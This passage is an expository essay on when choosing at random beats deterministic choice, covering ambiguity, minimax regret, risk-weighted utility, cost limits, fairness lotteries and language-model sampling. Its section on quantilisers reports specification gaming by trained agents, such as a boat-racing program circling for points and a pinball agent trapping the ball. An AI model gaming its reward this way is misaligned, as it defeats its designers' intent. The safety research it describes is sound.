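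Let P be her set of distributions and V*ₚ*(*a*) the expected value of action *a* under distribution *p*. A mixed strategy δ is then worth

min over *p* in P of Σₐ δ(*a*) V*ₚ*(*a*).

The mixture's lowest expected value is never less than the weighted average of the actions' own lowest expected values, and it can be more. When she judges two actions separately, she evaluates each under the distribution that is worst for it. But she must evaluate a mixture of them under a single distribution, and a distribution that is bad for one action may be good for the other.

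Zollman applies the rule to his traveller, who now knows only that her chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 per cent. The quick itinerary is still worth 1 if she makes her connection and 0 if she misses it. Suppose the slow one is worth 0.8 if there is a delay, because she is glad she chose it, and 0.3 if there isn't, because she regrets not taking the quick one.

| | Value if delay is 20% likely | Value if delay is 70% likely | Lowest |
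|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Quick with probability ⅓ | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

The rule strictly prefers the last row to either itinerary, although the traveller isn't indifferent between them.

The same reasoning applies to an agent who knows the probabilities but is unsure what to value. Zollman's second traveller must choose between a flight that suits his career and one that suits his family. If he considers every weighting of the two reasonable, each flight could be worth 0, while a fair coin is worth 0.5 under any weighting. *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (Loseto and Lucia, 2023) proves that an agent who judges options by the less favourable of two utility functions never needs to mix more than two actions. It also shows that games between two such agents can have equilibria in which a player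 strictly prefers her mixture to the actions in it. In matching pennies, by contrast, she is always indifferent between them.

### Five projects and a rainbow

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, ask when a random decision beats every deterministic one for an agent with no opponent and unlimited computing power. In one of their examples, a manager must pick one of five projects, with payoffs in millions of dollars. Each project has a good and a bad outcome. She thinks the two are about equally likely, but she may be wrong. The total error is limited, so it could make any one of projects 3, 4 and 5 certain to turn out badly, or make several of them somewhat less likely to succeed, but it couldn't make two of them certain to turn out badly at once.

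| Choice | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Average at even odds | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Project 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Project 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.05 |
| Project 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | −0.10 |
| Project 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | −0.51 |
| Draw 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 47, 30 and 23% | | | 2.31 | 1.48 |

The best single project guarantees 0.50 and the lottery 1.48. (The paper attributes the 0.50 to project 5, but by its own numbers it belongs to project 1.) The lottery gives the riskier projects lower probabilities, so it loses about 0.83 whichever of the three goes wrong, much as the guard's probabilities equalised the loss at the two targets.

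If the manager could divide her money among the projects in the same proportions, she would get the same guarantee without a lottery. Delage and colleagues prove more generally that randomising gains nothing if the agent can blend her options and, under her measure of risk, a blend is never riskier than the average of its parts. With such a measure, randomising can help only when she has to choose a single option.

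When the probabilities are known, even an agent who can't blend options gains nothing from randomising if, by her measure, a lottery over two options is never less risky than the safer one. Expected utility meets this condition, as do most of the measures used in finance.

Ambiguity can make randomising worthwhile. Delage and colleagues consider agents who judge each option by the worst of the probability distributions they consider possible. They prove that, for any risk measure these agents use that meets a mild continuity condition, there is some decision problem in which a lottery strictly beats every deterministic choice. The proof uses an urn with balls of *K* possible colours in unknown proportions. You name a colour, then lose 1 if you draw a ball of that colour and win 1 if you don't. Whichever colour you name, all the balls might be that colour, so the worst case is a certain loss.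 If you choose the colour at random, you lose with probability 1/*K* whatever is in the urn. With 100 colours, you win 0.98 on average.

This shows that such decisions exist, but not that they are common. In the project example, the lottery helps because no single error can ruin every project. Suppose a driver can take the north road or the south road, and a landslide may have blocked one of them. If she simply picks a road, it may be the blocked one, but tossing a coin gives her at least an even chance of getting through. If landslides could have blocked both roads, the coin guarantees nothing. In general, when all the options can be at their worst at the same time, the lowest value of a lottery is the weighted average of the options' lowest values, and the averaging argument applies again.

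The same distinction matters in Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities. If the uncertainty about each action is separate, the agent can in every situation take the action with the highest worst-case score. If one unknown affects several actions, as a landslide would, the agent may need to randomise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) therefore has the agent choose a probability distribution over actions in each situation.

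Some evidence suggests that the gain from randomising extends to scenarios that weren't used for planning. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) computed plans for blocking links in a network from only 20 scenarios, then tested them on new ones, measuring the average result in the worst cases. Randomised plans did better in every test, but the tests covered only networks where randomising had already improved the planned result by at least 1 per cent. The scenarios were also simulated, and an interdictor has an opponent, so the gain can't be attributed to ambiguity alone. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) extends the idea to shops, which can vary their prices easily and often don't know how customers will respond.

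### Dividing patients between treatments

The economist Charles Manski has applied a different rule, minimax regret, to choosing medical treatments. A decision's regret is how far it falls short of the best decision for the true probabilities. The rule is to choose the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent. Giving everyone the old treatment could lead to up to 30 fewer cures per 100 patients than the best decision, and giving everyone the new one could lead to up to 20 fewer. If a fraction *b* of patients get the new treatment, the shortfall is 30(1 − *b*) if the new treatment is as good as possible and 20*b* if it is as bad as possible. The two shortfalls are equal at *b* = 0.6, where the shortfall is at most 12.

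Maximising the lowest expected value would give everyone the old treatment, because any use of the new one lowers the guaranteed cure rate. A rule based on regret can instead favour a mixture of the two treatments, because regret also counts missed opportunities.

A doctor with one patient would have to draw lots to follow this advice, but with 1,000 patients she can give the new treatment to 600, which is a deterministic plan. Drawing lots to decide which 600 patients get it is still useful, because it lets her compare the two groups and later move everyone to the better treatment.

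Minimax regret is awkward in that adding a treatment nobody receives can change how patients are divided between the others. A third treatment might cure 60 per cent of patients if the new one cures 30 per cent, and none if the new one cures 80 per cent, with its cure rate falling in a straight line between those points. The rule gives this treatment to no one, but adding it to the list reduces the new treatment's share of patients from 60 per cent to 40, because it changes what the best decision would have been.

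### After the draw

Zollman's main objection to randomising under ambiguity concerns what happens once the traveller learns the result. Suppose a friend makes the draw and books the ticket. Beforehand, the traveller values the lottery at 0.533. If the friend tells her she has the quick itinerary, her valuation drops to 0.3 and she wishes she had booked the slow one. If she has the slow one, it drops to 0.4 and she would like to draw again. Either result lowers her valuation by at least 0.13, so she would give up that much value to avoid being told, even though knowing would not change which flight she takes.

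In the game with white, green and yellow balls, wanting to reconsider can remove the whole benefit of tossing a coin. If the coin picks green, the player faces a bet that might have no chance of winning, so she would rather toss again. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that she could go on tossing forever, or give up and bet on white. If she foresees that, she may as well bet on white at once and accept a 49 per cent chance of winning instead of 50.

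The objection depends on when the worst distribution is chosen. If someone can refill the urn after seeing how the coin lands, the player's worst-case chance of winning is again 0. But if the urn is already filled, betting by the coin wins half the time, whether she tosses it before or after drawing the ball. Her valuation changes after the toss only because she then looks for the worst distribution for one colour instead of for the whole plan.

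Delage and colleagues suggest that the manager can keep to the plan by having someone else carry out the draw, signing a contract that penalises her for departing from the plan, or announcing it in advance so that her reputation depends on following it. They accept that some people will see the change of mind as a reason to reject such measures of risk altogether. They reply that many organisations already use these measures, and that those that ignore lotteries may be getting worse results by their own standards.

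That reply to the organisations is fair, but it doesn't explain why the traveller should value a plan differently from the ticket it gives her. The better defence is that the guarantee belongs to the plan. A player who judges every bet afresh ends up with white, which is worse than the coin for every possible urn. If she cares about worst cases, she has a reason to keep to her plan, much as the absent-minded driver had a reason to keep to the one she made at the office.

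### A single prior

A Bayesian can give the same reply as for the penalty kick. She has a single probability distribution over the urn's contents, so tossing a coin gains her nothing.

The minimax theorem connects the two approaches. If the set of distributions includes all averages of its members, the best guarantee equals the value of the best action under the least favourable distribution. For the traveller, that distribution puts the chance of a delay at 46.7 per cent, which makes both itineraries worth 0.533. A Bayesian with that belief would be indifferent between using the same lottery and simply choosing either itinerary. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a general result, based on work by Abraham Wald in 1947, that someone who can randomise and stick to the result never has to make a choice that expected utility couldn't justify.

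The Bayesian gives up the guarantee. If she settles on 45 per cent instead of 46.7, she books the quick itinerary and values it at 0.55, but if the true chance is 70 per cent, it is worth only 0.3. She will say that her 45 per cent already allows for that possibility, but this may not reassure someone who has no good grounds for choosing 45 over 50.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument when they think it over. They let 54 people bet on white, green or yellow, or choose a coin that a third party would toss after the balls had been drawn. Of these, 37 per cent chose white and 26 per cent the coin. Another 56 people first watched two short videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out, and the other that nobody knows the chance of winning once the coin has landed. In this group, 23 per cent chose white and 55 per cent the coin.

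When the coin wasn't on the list and people could only imagine tossing one, similar videos didn't make white less popular. Among people who didn't see the videos, 45 per cent chose white, compared with 58 per cent of those who did, a difference that could be chance. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that up to about a third of people want a lottery but can't set one up and stick to it themselves. This is plausible, but they hadn't planned the comparison behind it, and 17 per cent of those without the coin option said the videos had made their preferences less clear.

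Experimenters can also supply the lottery by accident, because they often ask several questions and pay for one chosen at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that this may already give participants the hedge that Raiffa described. Someone who bets on red in one question and black in the next has an even chance overall, so her answers may hide her dislike of ambiguity. Kuzmics and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each person for a single choice.

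### Quantilisers

The designer of an AI system may be unsure what its instructions leave out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Such failures have occurred on a small scale. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in a small circle instead of finishing the race.

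Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the quantiliser as a safer design in a 2016 paper. It needs a fraction *q* and a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans people would follow in practice. The quantiliser ranks the plans by the score it is set to maximise, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws a plan at random from that part. If the distribution is of people's plans, the quantiliser imitates people when *q* = 1 and picks the highest-scoring plan they might follow as *q* approaches 0.

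Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of plan *a*, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and assume it is never negative. The quantiliser discards some plans and scales up the probabilities of the rest by at most 1/*q*, so it chooses plan *a* with a probability Q(*a*) of no more than D(*a*)/*q*. Its expected hidden cost is therefore

Σₐ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σₐ D(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The right side is 1/*q* times the expected hidden cost of the trusted distribution. The expected hidden cost of choosing from the top 10 per cent is therefore at most 10 times that of imitating people, and for the top 1 per cent it is at most 100 times.

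Suppose people are equally likely to follow any of 1,000 trading plans, whose visible profits are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The plan with the highest visible profit also crashes the market, at a hidden cost of 10,000, and the others have no hidden cost.

| Method | Average profit | Expected hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people (*q* = 1) | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |
| Top 10 per cent | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
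| Top 1 per cent | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximise profit | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

A designer who knew which plan was dangerous would rule it out and take the next one. If she knows only that the average hidden cost of what people do is at most 10, any single plan might account for all of that cost, so no deterministic choice can guarantee an expected hidden cost below 10,000. Choosing at random among 100 plans guarantees an expected hidden cost of at most 100. Taylor proved that when hidden costs can be arbitrarily large but never negative, some quantiliser gives the best guarantee of any strategy. The urn example has the same structure, with colours in place of the plans that might be harmful.

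Drawing again is dangerous here. If the program drew two of the top 100 plans and used the more profitable one, its chance of choosing the plan that crashes the market would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and its expected hidden cost would rise to 199. Drawing many times and keeping the most profitable plan would make the program a maximiser again.

Carey shows that the guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. If it omits unlimited benefits as well as harms, the designer can infer little from a low average hidden cost, since a huge benefit in one plan could offset serious harm in all the top ones. In that case, only imitating people has a guarantee. If the benefits are unlimited but the harm from any plan has a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score or imitating people. Choosing at random among the top plans sacrifices some of the score and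 offers no protection, because all of them might carry the maximum harm.

Carey also tested the idea in three simple simulations by training programs on the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, these quantilisers did better by the designer's standard than programs that maximised the score. In pinball, a maximiser learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. The strictest quantiliser, with *q* = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forwards. But quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a task with a car on a hill and in pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The programs only approximated true quantilisers, however, so the results are better evidence of how hard the method is to apply than of whether the bound holds.

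The bound's usefulness depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people's own plans sometimes cause disasters, the quantiliser may cause them up to 1/*q* times as often. The bound also helps little with tasks that people almost never manage. If only one human plan in a million would work, *q* has to be about one in a million for the quantiliser to succeed reliably, and its expected hidden cost could then be a million times that of human plans.

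Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each, so the full sequence has a chance of one in a billion. A program that draws from the top 10 per cent at every step could make each step 10 times as likely and the disaster 1,000 times as likely. Drawing once from the top 10 per cent of complete plans limits the increase to a factor of 10, but requires the program to rank whole plans in advance.

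Later work has taken up some of these problems. LessWrong, an online forum, lists work by Vanessa Kosoy on quantilisers for finite Markov decision processes and by Jobst Heitzig on systems that aim for a set level of success instead of the maximum. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, still describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

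## Can risk attitudes, budgets or fairness make a lottery the best choice?

In the urn game, the coin helped someone who didn't know the probabilities. An agent may still do best by choosing at random even if she knows all the probabilities and nobody is trying to predict her choice. This can happen if she doesn't value a lottery at the average of its prizes, if a rule limits her average spending, or if she has to decide who gets something that can't be divided.

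### Risk-weighted utility

Disliking risk doesn't by itself refute the averaging argument. In the standard theory, a cautious person gains less utility from each extra pound than from the last, but she still averages utilities, so tossing a coin can't help her. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed that people also differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

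Her rule starts from another way of writing expected utility, which a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), sets out. Take the utility of the worst outcome, then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. If the utilities from worst to best are *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, the expected utility is

*u*₁ + Σⱼ P(at least *u*ⱼ) × (*u*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ₋₁), with *j* running from 2 to *k*.

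Buchak replaces each probability *p* in this sum with *r*(*p*), where *r* is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the sum stays the same. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.25, which makes the agent cautious. If *r*(*p*) = √*p*, it gets a weight of about 0.71, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

Zollman gives an example with two gambles and the square-root weighting. The table adds the cautious weighting for comparison.

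| | 10% chance | 90% chance | Expected utility | Value with √*p* | Value with *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | −10 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.38 | −0.28 |
| Gamble 2 | 10 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.79 | −1.88 |
| Fair coin between them | | | 0 | 2.41 | −1.76 |

With the coin, all four outcomes are possible. The agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least −2, a 50 per cent chance of at least 2 and a 5 per cent chance of 10, so the risk-seeker values the coin at

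−10 + 8√0.95 + 4√0.5 + 8√0.05 ≈ 2.41.

Her best mixture takes gamble 1 with probability 0.517 and is worth about 2.42. She likes mixing because she weights chances by their square roots, which exaggerates small ones. Tossing the coin halves her chance of winning 10, but the weight she gives that chance falls only from 0.32 to 0.22.

Whether mixing can help depends on the shape of *r*. As the agent shifts probability from one gamble to the other, every probability in the sum changes linearly. If the agent is cautious in the sense that *r* curves upwards, as *p*² does, the value of a mixture is therefore never more than the weighted average of the two gambles' values. No lottery then beats the better gamble, so Buchak's rule gives such an agent no reason to toss a coin.

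Doody points out in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that for a risk-averse person who maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, tossing a coin between two equally good options is often worse than taking one of them. Suppose she weights the probability *p* of getting at least a given amount by *r*(*p*) = *p*², and can have either 0.25 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. Both are worth 0.25 to her. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives her 0 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which she values at only about 0.19.

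The risk-seeker gains only if she treats the toss and the gamble that follows as a single lottery. If she instead sees the toss as a gamble whose prizes are worth 1.38 and 1.79 to her, a fair coin is worth 1.67, and no coin, however biased, is worth more than 1.79. She will take this second view once the coin has landed, and if it selects gamble 1, she will wish she had chosen gamble 2.

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone should follow such a rule. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends it against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who hold that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Even if she is right, the rule doesn't require anyone to prefer lotteries, and it permits that preference only in people who give extra weight to good outcomes.

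### Do people choose to randomise?

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. To find out whether they do this deliberately, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of gambles that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one pair, the first gamble paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

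The students first answered each question three times, with other questions in between. Later they answered some of the questions three times in a row, knowing they would be repeated. The experimenters paid for only one round, chosen at random, so picking the first gamble twice and the second once amounted to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first gamble. When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of students changed their answer at least once. When they came in a row, 71 per cent still did, almost always on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. Of the students who explained their answers, 79 per cent said they had varied them deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

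The students could also pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Neither an agent who maximises expected utility nor a cautious follower of Buchak's rule would pay for that. Agranov and Ortoleva show how paying could make sense, using a model in which people have several utility functions and judge each gamble by the least favourable one.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews other experiments that found similar behaviour. In one, 95 per cent of participants chose a mixture at least once when they could set the probabilities themselves. In a German university admissions system that asked for several rankings and used one at random, 14 per cent of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even when they had no strategic reason to. However, early results suggest that the people who like randomising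 over gains dislike it over losses.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge. They think noise in people's judgement explains most of the inconsistency, and that people waver more when the options are closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in value predicted little, but they used only pairs that were close in value ("hard") or far apart ("easy"). When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added intermediate pairs, value differences predicted inconsistency well. They also found that the mixtures people chose explicitly did not match the proportions in their repeated choices.

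In their third experiment, participants chose to pay for a coin flip only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. But about a quarter paid at least once, close to the 29 per cent in the original study. The two teams agree that some people will pay for a coin flip, but disagree about how much of everyday inconsistency this explains. The reanalysis of the original data covers only the repetitions that were far apart, so it doesn't explain why some people varied their answers when the same question came three times in a row.

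Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested the motive for mixing more directly with 900 participants. Participants first mixed two gambles in whatever proportions they liked, then chose how to mix one of the original gambles with the mixture they had made. Someone who made the mixture because she liked it best should then put all the weight on it, but fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted that pattern. About three-quarters fitted noisy choice, in which people lean towards the same gamble both times, although someone setting the weights at random would also fit it about half the time.

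Some researchers think noise is not a sufficient explanation. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the original pattern and found that people mixed most when striking features of the gambles favored different options, such as when one gamble had a higher chance of the top prize but also a higher chance of the bottom one. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), making a choice had a small cost and leaving it to a computer was free, and a majority of people knowingly left some choices to chance.

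The fact that people choose to mix, whatever their motive, doesn't show that mixing is wise. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023), in *Stable Randomisation*, asked people to make the same choice 20 times at once. Some mixed in every kind of task, even when one option offered better chances at every level of payoff and no plausible attitude to risk would make mixing worthwhile.

### A limit on average cost

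A limit on average cost can give a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on personal preference. Suppose a courier can send each parcel by air, which is worth 10 and costs 4, or by road, which is worth 4 and costs 1, and the average cost may not exceed 2. Sending everything by air breaks the limit. Sending everything by road earns 4 per parcel and leaves half the allowance unspent. If the courier uses air with probability *x*, the average cost is 1 + 3*x* and the average value is 4 + 6*x*. The best choice is therefore the highest *x* the limit allows, ⅓, which earns an average of 6 per parcel.

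The average of 6 still lies between 4 and 10, consistent with the averaging argument. Randomising is the best choice here because the better option breaks the limit on its own but not as part of the mixture.

The averaging argument applies again if a charge replaces the limit. At a charge of 2 for each unit of cost, air is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and road is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the courier is indifferent between them. At 1.9 it would send everything by air, and at 2.1 everything by road. No charge makes the courier strictly prefer sending exactly a third of its parcels by air, which is the best share under the limit.

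A limit on cost can also make randomizing the best choice over many linked decisions. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent must keep its expected total cost below a limit. The first section showed that a policy's total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted, and its total cost depends on the same counts. The possible sets of counts form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Without a limit, some corner is best. The limit rules out part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie on an edge between two corners, which represents a policy that randomizes.

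At two corners joined by an edge, the agent normally acts differently in only one situation. With one limit, it therefore needs to randomise in at most one situation, between two actions. Each further limit may require one more random choice. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, which isn't so without a limit.

### When taking turns works as well

If the courier can keep count of its parcels, it can match the lottery's average cost and earnings without randomising. Sending one parcel by air and the next two by road, over and over, costs 6 and earns 18 for every three parcels. This rotation also keeps to the budget more reliably. Over 30 parcels, it costs exactly 60, while the lottery costs more than that about 42 per cent of the time.

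To follow a rotation, the courier needs memory or a schedule written by someone else. A rotation can also do worse than a lottery when early decisions matter most. Suppose each parcel counts for a quarter as much as the one before, so the first carries three-quarters of the total weight. Sending the first parcel by air breaks the limit. If the courier sends it by road and every later parcel by air, air gets only a quarter of the weight and the average value is 5.5. A lottery still has an expected value of 6. But if each parcel counts for half as much as the one before, alternating between road and air, starting with road, gives air exactly a third of the weight, and the courier again doesn't need a lottery.

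For a single parcel, it matters whether the limit applies to the expected cost or the actual cost. The lottery keeps the expected cost at 2, but the courier spends 4 one time in three. If it has only 2 to spend, it must use the road rather than choose at random.

### Tests with a limit on false alarms

Statisticians face the same problem when they test one hypothesis against another. Suppose an inspector flips a coin ten times to find out whether it is fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and she may call at most 5 per cent of fair coins biased. If she calls a coin biased when it lands heads nine or ten times, she misjudges 1.1 per cent of fair coins and catches 38 per cent of biased ones. If she also included coins with eight heads, she would misjudge 5.5 per cent of fair coins, just over the limit.

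In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma that identifies the best test. The inspector divides the probability of her result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first. She accuses if this ratio is above a cutoff, acquits if it is below, and randomises if it equals the cutoff. She should therefore always accuse after nine or ten heads, and accuse with probability 0.89 after eight. She then accuses exactly 5 per cent of fair coins and catches 65 per cent of biased ones.

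As in Bellman and Blackwell's poker games, the data can replace the random draw. Eight heads in ten flips can come in 45 orders, all equally likely. The inspector can choose 40 of them in advance and, after eight heads, accuse only if the flips came in one of those orders. This deterministic test accuses 4.98 per cent of fair coins and catches 64 per cent of biased ones. Five flips have too few possible orders for this. Each order has a 3.1 per cent chance if the coin is fair, so a deterministic test can accuse on only one of them. It catches 33 per cent of biased coins, while the best randomised test catches 38 per cent.

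Few statisticians use randomised tests in practice, because two inspectors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts. The 5 per cent limit is usually a convention. If the inspector can accept a limit of 5.5 per cent, she can accuse after every result of eight or more heads and catch 68 per cent of biased coins without a random draw. If she can assign a probability to the coin being biased and knows how bad each mistake would be, she can minimise her expected loss, and the averaging argument applies.

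### A coin between two people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's proposal to rank social choices by expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need something that only one of them can have, and it would be worth 1 to either. Giving it to Ann or to Bob produces a total of 1, and tossing a coin produces an expected total of 1, so all three options are equally good on Harsanyi's view. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better than giving the thing to Ann, because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

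One way to side with Diamond is to change how we value lotteries. If a choice is only as good as the worse-off person's chance of getting the item, then giving it to Ann or to Bob scores 0 and tossing a fair coin scores ½. The value function is no longer convex, and randomising is strictly best.

The usual reply keeps expected utility and includes fairness in the description of the outcomes. "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because somebody picked her" are then different outcomes. If either person getting it is worth 1.2 after a fair toss but only 1 after being picked, tossing the coin has the higher expected utility. This reply also explains why we shouldn't toss again when Bob loses and complains. He has already had his fair chance, and a second toss would take away Ann's.

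Zollman points out that on this description the coin no longer mixes the original options, because it leads to outcomes that neither of them could produce. The averaging argument therefore still holds. But if an outcome can include anything about how it came about, expected utility can accommodate almost any preference, including the "joy of flipping the coin", so it rules out very little. Defenders of the reply need to say which differences between outcomes count. Being treated fairly seems a much better candidate than the date on the coin.

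People do appear to treat choices between persons differently from choices that affect only themselves. In an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe in their review, participants could keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, choose €5 each, or toss a coin to decide. About a third tossed the coin, compared with 6 per cent when the choice was between money and a mug for themselves.

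Tossing a coin can also protect the chooser's reputation. Zollman imagines a judgemental acquaintance who offers him a choice between a large and a small cookie, and who will call him greedy if he takes the large one and falsely modest if he takes the small one. Tossing a coin avoids both charges. But he would do even better if he could fake the toss and take the large cookie, so the benefit comes from appearing fair.

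As with the courier, taking turns can replace the coin if the choice comes up often enough. A parent who can't attend both a softball game and a concert can go to one this month and the other next month, but two patients who need the same kidney can't take turns.

### Lotteries for goods that algorithms allocate

Schools have used lotteries to admit students, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that organisations should also use lotteries when they allocate jobs, benefits and medical care with the help of a predictive model. These organisations normally rank people by the model's score and serve them from the top of the list until the resource runs out.

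The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness concerns people's claims, which are what they are owed because of need, merit or desert. He argues that if two people with equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have none. He proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The losers get what he calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the good itself.

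Suppose claims to a kidney depend on the chance of surviving with it, and two patients have chances of 0.51 and 0.49. Giving it to the first patient saves a life with probability 0.51, and a lottery weighted by those chances does so with probability 0.5002, so respecting both claims makes very little difference to the chance of saving a life. If the patients' chances are 0.75 and 0.25, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.625, and the lottery saves one fewer life for every eight kidneys on average. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can also be very unfair, as when a patient who would only lose a finger without a medicine wins it over a patient who would die without it.

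Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which serves people with the strongest claims outright and draws lots only among those near the cutoff. This answers Hooker, but it departs from Broome, because people with weak claims again have no chance. It also creates new cutoffs, and someone just below the lower one can make the complaint that the lottery was meant to answer.

Their second argument concerns many organisations using the same system. They cite a 2023 report that more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies were using the same supplier of hiring software, HireVue. Suppose ten firms each interview 25 of the same 100 equally good applicants. If all the firms use the same ranking, 75 people get no interview anywhere. If each firm draws lots, only about 6 people get none. The firms hold the same number of interviews either way, but the lottery spreads them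 among more people. The firms have to draw separately, as the two copies with two tasks did, because a single shared draw would shut out 75 people again.

Jain and colleagues used 2003 Swiss records on people who had lost their jobs to measure how much a lottery would reduce the accuracy of targeting. The aim was to reserve help for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, as 44 per cent of those who received no help were. When models chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, an average of 63.3 per cent of those chosen stayed unemployed that long. Filling half of the places by drawing lots among people near the cutoff lowered this figure by about 0.8 percentage points.

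A more selective lottery reduced accuracy less. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on different random samples of the data. They gave a place to everyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter, and drew lots for the remaining places among people on whom the versions disagreed, with better chances for those whom more versions had chosen. For one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 per cent of the places, and the share of all places that went to the right people fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. For a less stable type, the lottery allocated 74 per cent of the places, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

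Jain and colleagues' results suggest that an organisation loses very little by holding a lottery among people near the cutoff, because ranking them adds almost no value there. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that this loss may be an illusion when predictions are uncertain. Even with uncertain scores, the person with the higher score is still the better choice on average, and the lottery did slightly worse than the ranking in all the paper's comparisons on these data. Anyone who thinks that having had a chance is worth nothing to someone who loses the lottery still has no reason to accept even a small loss, unless spreading opportunities more widely is valuable in itself.

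They don't extend the argument to criminal trials. A defendant has a claim to a correct verdict on her own case, and she isn't competing with other defendants for a limited number of acquittals.

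## When does variation in a language model's answers help, and when does it hurt?

An organisation that ranks applicants by a predictive model's score has to add a lottery if it wants one. Language models usually have a lottery built in, because they pick each piece of an answer by chance. The way servers do arithmetic also makes their answers vary, though nobody chose this.

### One token at a time

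A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/T).

This is the softmax rule from the section on predictors, with tokens in place of actions. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at temperature ½ and about 1.4 times as likely at temperature 2. Here is the effect on three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1.

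| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula can't divide by zero, so programs treat temperature zero as greedy decoding, which means taking the highest-scoring token every time. Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

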